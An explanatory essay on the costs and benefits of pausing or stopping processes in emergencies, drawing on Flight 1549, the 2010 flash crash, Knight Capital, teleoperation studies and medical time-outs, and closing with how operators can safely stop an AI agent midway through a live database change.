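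The harm done during a pause depends largely on whether the process also stops. An illness keeps developing while a doctor thinks, but a train driver who is unsure about a signal can stop the train and then has time to call the signaller.

### A worked example

The crew in the earlier timing example needed a median of 8 minutes and had a median of 15 available, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.3. If the crew pauses for 2 minutes before acting, the median time required rises to about 10 minutes. The table uses the NRC's formula to combine the chance of a mistake with the chance of being late.

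| | Chance of a mistake | Chance of being late | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine event, no pause | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Routine event, 2-minute pause | 1% | 24% | 25% |
| Confusing event, no pause | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| Confusing event, 2-minute pause | 5% | 24% | 28% |

In the routine event, the pause halves the number of mistakes but still makes failure much more likely. A crew that makes mistakes less than about 12 per cent of the time can't gain from this pause, even if the pause eliminates all of them. In the confusing event, the pause makes failure less likely if it cuts the chance of a mistake from 20 per cent to below about 9 per cent.

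A shorter pause can be worth taking even if it prevents fewer mistakes. Pausing for thirty seconds would raise the chance of being late to only about 16 or 17 per cent, so in the confusing event it would be worth taking if it cut mistakes from 20 per cent to 17.

The example leaves out several things:

- It treats a late action and a wrong action as equally bad.
- It assumes that no harm builds up during the pause. If a failure costs 1,000, the pause in the confusing event saves about 31, so it pays only if the process does less than about 15 of harm a minute in the meantime.
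- It keeps the spread of the time required at 0.5. If the pause always lasts exactly 2 minutes, the chance of being late is about 22 per cent instead of 24.
- It assumes that the time available and the time required are independent.

The effect of the pause on mistakes is also invented, and an organisation would have to measure it with its own crews in a simulator. The crew can vary its policy by event, acting at once in routine cases and pausing only in confusing ones, if it can tell them apart quickly.

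### Time-dependent utility

Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, give a formal version of this rule. They score each outcome by what someone does, what is really wrong and when the person acts. The expected value of an action at time t is

EU(action, t) = sum over possible states of [probability of the state × u(action, state, t)]

One way to measure the harm of delay in emergency medicine is to ask someone to imagine having an acute illness and choosing between treatment at a given moment and a gamble. The gamble either kills them instantly and painlessly or removes the illness as if it had never happened. The person names the risk of death at which the two options seem equally good. If that risk is 1.0 per cent for treatment now and 1.3 per cent for treatment a minute later, the person considers the minute's delay as bad as an extra 0.3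 percentage points of risk. That is 3,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), or 50 for each second of delay.

Delay can also change which action is best. Suppose treating a patient who doesn't have the illness does 20 units of harm, and treating one who has it prevents 80. A doctor should then treat if the probability of illness is above 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20 per cent. If delay reduces the harm prevented to 30 units, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40 per cent. A doctor who thinks the probability is 30 per cent should therefore treat immediately, but not after the delay.

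Horvitz and Rutledge built a program called Protos that decides how long to keep calculating. It works in a cycle:

1. Narrow the range within which the probability of an illness must lie.
2. Estimate how much another round of calculation would improve the decision.
3. Subtract the cost of the delay.
4. Continue if the result is positive. Otherwise, recommend the best action on the current estimate.

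In one test case, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem that required ventilation, which is itself dangerous, or a minor reaction. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. When the researchers made delay less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds, until it had proved that further calculation could not change the recommendation. A complete calculation would have led to the same recommendation in the first run, but the researchers note that this does not always happen.

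Protos looks only one round ahead, so it may stop too early when one more round would not help but five would settle the question. One of the two researchers, an emergency physician, also supplied the medical judgements, so the test cases illustrate the method but do not show that it improves care.

Nobody can do this calculation in their head while a patient is struggling to breathe, but an organisation can do it beforehand and use the result to set a time limit, such as "if the cause is still unclear after 20 seconds, start treatment B". Horvitz and Barry later used the same kind of time-dependent values to choose which information to show shuttle controllers.

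### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River a little over three minutes after the aircraft reached its highest point, 3,060 feet. All 155 people on board got out, five with serious injuries.

An aircraft without thrust keeps losing height, so the longer its pilots take to decide, the fewer places they can reach. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes simulator tests in which pilots tried to reach a runway at LaGuardia or nearby Teterboro. Eight of 15 usable attempts succeeded, and in all eight the pilots turned towards the airport immediately. One attempt failed when the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need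 to recognise the loss of thrust and decide what to do.

The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival. One failed attempt after a delay is weak evidence, since that would happen half the time even if the chance of success were 50 per cent. But almost half the attempts in the simulator failed even though the pilots knew what was coming, so a real crew would probably have done worse.

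Each second also made a runway harder to reach, while the river stayed within reach for longer. If the pilots had spent another half minute checking whether they could get back to LaGuardia, they would have used up the height they needed to get there.

The pilots gained some time to think by dividing the work. The captain flew, spoke to air traffic control and looked for a place to land, while the first officer worked through the checklist for a double engine failure. Airbus had designed that checklist for failures above 20,000 feet. The crew had no time to start the last two of its three parts, which covered flying without engines and landing on water.

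When fire broke out on Swissair flight 111 in 1998, the crew's checklist would have taken about 20 to 30 minutes to complete, but the aircraft crashed 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire.

The NTSB recommended emergency checklist guidelines that account for the time each checklist needs and cover "gates", points where pilots check whether to skip ahead. A NASA witness gave the example "if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet, then go to step 27". Designers place this pause of a second or two where it is most likely to save time. On flight 1549, the gate in the example would have sent the crew to the later steps almost at once.

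### The five-second trading halt in 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within minutes in what is known as the flash crash. Mother Jones (2010) quotes findings by staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one firm's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. In the same period, all longer-term sellers together sold over 80,000 contracts net, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

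At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buying interest increased, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

Few people could have understood the crash during the five-second halt. According to the trade association FIA, the exchange designed the halt to interrupt a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale pushes the price lower and can trigger the next. Traders could still place orders during the halt, so buyers had a chance to respond before the next sale. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let them do so, although it has an interest in saying that its safeguard worked.

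The halt disrupted trading very little. At its average rate, the algorithm would have sold just over 200 contracts in those five seconds, less than 1 per cent of what it had already sold. Traders could still execute their orders afterwards, so most lost only a few seconds.

Prices might have recovered without the halt, and researchers can't replay the afternoon to find out. The close timing suggests the halt probably had some effect, and a slide that staff at the SEC (2010) prepared that month also dates the rebound to the halt. The recovery was incomplete. CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm kept selling until 2:51 and dates a second liquidity crisis to about 2:45. The halt applied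 to one contract and didn't stop trading in everything connected to it.

### Knight Capital

Two years later, the broker Knight Capital had no such automatic halt on its order system. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, customers' orders activated old code on that server, which kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

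The staff had several chances to stop it:

- From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails naming an error in the order system. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived.
- At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.
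- Technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

The losses averaged about $10 million for each minute the system ran. It kept trading while the technicians paused to diagnose the fault, so each minute of diagnosis cost about that much. Disconnecting the system from the market first would have prevented further unwanted trades while they looked for the cause.

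The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for stopping the system when it behaved abnormally and had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The staff therefore had to work out what was wrong while also deciding whether it was bad enough to stop a system that handled about 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares.

### Moving and waiting

People who control a machine through a delayed picture often learn to pause without being told. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), most operators of a remote arm made a move and waited to see its result before making the next one. Someone who keeps moving while watching a delayed picture may correct an error they have already corrected, and overshoot.

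Ferrell used a simple arm. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested three people on a more realistic one that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. They stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg while watching video delayed by 3.5 seconds. All three moved and waited, although nobody had told them to.

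Each wait added just over 3.5 seconds to the task, so ten waits added more than 35 seconds. The operators made large movements with few waits when precision didn't matter. When precision mattered and mistakes were most likely, they made many small movements and waited after each one.

Waiting did little harm because the blocks stayed where they were. But the operators had trouble keeping the control still for 3.5 seconds, and their breathing alone could move it enough to spoil a precise alignment.

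A supervisor can also remove these pauses by accident. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes tests for remote surgery with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials, participants began alternating between moving and pausing, so the researchers set a pace and a time limit to prevent it. An employer who sets a target for tasks per hour may have the same effect.

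In a dynamic task, the situation changes during each wait. A remotely driven vehicle keeps moving while its driver waits after each turn of the wheel. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) therefore propose adding an act-and-wait strategy to stabilise the remote driver's control. In a control room, waiting makes sense if the last order will take effect before the process can reach its limit. Otherwise, operators need a faster measurement or an automatic response.

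### Ten seconds for ten minutes

Anaesthetists teach a rule called "10 seconds for 10 minutes". When a crisis begins, or when treatment isn't working, the team takes about ten seconds to sum up the problem, ask for other views and agree on the next steps. The pause is meant to make the next ten minutes go better.

A pause this short is worthwhile even if it prevents only a few mistakes. In the worked example, ten extra seconds would raise the chance of being late by less than one percentage point, so if the crew makes mistakes 20 per cent of the time, reducing that to 19 per cent is enough to justify the pause. In a cardiac arrest, ten seconds without chest compressions could do harm, but one person can continue them while the others talk.

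There is little direct evidence for the rule. *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training* (2024) describes medical and nursing students who took similar time-outs while treating a simulated child. They used the time-outs to review what they had done, collect ideas and plan the next 10 minutes. The study records how the teams behaved but not whether the time-outs improved the child's treatment.

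*Impact of a stress coping strategy on perceived stress levels and performance* reports a randomised trial of a related technique, in which one group asked two structuring questions aloud during a simulated resuscitation. They felt less stress than the control group, but their performance was not significantly different. The technique seems not to have slowed them down much, but the trial does not show that it led to better decisions. The case for the ten-second rule therefore depends mostly on how little time it takes.

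### What makes a pause cheap

A pause does the least damage if the system has a safe state, a condition in which people can hold it without the harm growing. A stopped train is usually in one. But many safe states are temporary. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, so it remains safe only while the cooling works. An aircraft can circle while its pilots solve a problem, but only until fuel runs low. Designers should therefore work out how long each safe state lasts and what people have to do to maintain it.

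Stopping a system may also leave some of the danger in place. When Knight's trading system stopped, the firm still held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Staff had to deal with these, and a change in share prices could have increased the firm's losses.

Automatic triggers can stop a system without waiting for people to notice the problem and decide to act. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions grew by $2 million in less than a second, and even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the system after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

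A trigger for pausing needs a measurement that stays current when the tempo rises. Knight could not have used its monitoring tool for this, because the tool lagged most when trading was heaviest.

Some problems don't match any trigger, so people also need authority to stop the system without asking permission. If a technician at Knight had needed four minutes to find a manager and get permission, the firm would have lost about $40 million in that time at its average rate of loss. In the paediatric simulations, any team member, including the nursing students, could call a time-out. An organisation can put this authority in writing, name the people who hold it on each shift, and state that they can act on reasonable suspicion before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

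People can also rehearse the stop itself. During robotic surgery, staff may have to detach the robot before they can start chest compressions. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (2026), six teams practised this emergency three times. The average time from the start of the emergency to the first compression fell from 58 seconds to 32, and the time before they began detaching the robot fell from about 19 seconds to 7. The study had no comparison group, and the teams knew what to expect by the third round, so they would probably be slower in a real emergency. Still, most organisations could run a similar drill without new equipment.

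### Whether easy stopping leads to false stops

If anyone can stop a system, people will sometimes stop it for no good reason. Managers may object that these false stops will cost more than the accidents they prevent. Whether they do depends on two costs and a probability. Let S be the cost of stopping, H the harm that a stop would prevent if the fault is real, and p the probability that it is real. Stopping pays if

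p × H > S

Ten minutes of faulty trading cost Knight about $100 million on average. If disconnecting the system for ten minutes would have cost $5 million in lost business, staff should have disconnected it as soon as they thought the chance of a real fault was above 5 per cent. A large position that nobody could explain probably met that standard.

The objection is stronger when stops are frequent. Suppose a trigger causes 20 false stops a year at $5 million each, and prevents a fault like Knight's that would happen once in ten years. The false stops cost $100 million a year, while preventing the fault saves about $46 million a year on average. The firm would do better without the trigger, or with a less sensitive one.

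If each false stop lasts one minute and costs $500,000, the annual cost drops to $10 million, and the trigger saves more than it costs if it catches more than about one fault in five. Making stops shorter and restarts easier can therefore be as useful as making the trigger more accurate. Because the halt in Chicago lasted only five seconds, its trigger could be wrong fairly often and still be worth using.

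Deciding whether to pause is harder at a chemical plant, where a restart takes hours and can be dangerous. Frequent false stops may also lead staff to bypass the trigger. An opponent who learns what sets it off could force a stop, for example by sending decoys towards an air defence battery that stops firing when it detects too many targets.

Stopping or continuing may also affect the operator differently from the organisation. If managers blame operators for lost production but not for keeping a troubled unit running, as the operators at Milford Haven did for hours, operators will tend to stop too late. Managers can correct this by treating reasonable false stops as a normal part of running the system. They should still record each one and look for the cause, because a cluster of false stops may mean that a sensor is failing.

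### Where a stop command does not help

Some systems have no safe state within reach. Switching off an aircraft's controls in flight, for example, would make it crash. Designers of such systems have to prepare fallback actions instead of a stop. For pilots in the situation of flight 1549, these might include a glide speed, a list of places to land and a short checklist for low altitude. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state is useful only if the designer has created such a state.

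An AI agent that is changing a live system can create a similar problem. Suppose one is moving an online shop's customer accounts to a new database. It has copied 60 per cent of them and switched the login page to the new database. If someone stops it now, the other 40 per cent of customers can't log in. If the agent is damaging the records as it copies them, letting it finish may be worse. Reversing the change could also fail, especially if customers have placed new orders since the switch.

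Knight's staff faced a half-finished change of this kind, with new software on seven servers and old code on the eighth. When they tried to reverse the change, they spread the fault. Disconnecting the system from the market would have been safer because they could have done it without knowing which server was wrong. For an AI agent, the equivalent is withdrawing its permission to write to the live system and, if necessary, putting the shop into maintenance mode until staff know what state the data is in.

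Designers can make such changes easier to stop by dividing them into small steps that each leave the system working. In the example, the agent would copy all the accounts, check them, and then switch the login page. Many databases can also group changes into a transaction, applying either all of them or none. A transaction can't recall an email or payment the agent has already sent, so those steps may need a person's approval beforehand.

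Operators may also need two commands, one that stops the agent immediately and one that stops it after the current step. The immediate stop is better if the step is doing harm. Otherwise, finishing the step usually leaves less to repair. Staff can test both commands on a copy of the system by stopping the agent at random points and timing how long they take to restore normal service. This recovery time counts toward the time required.
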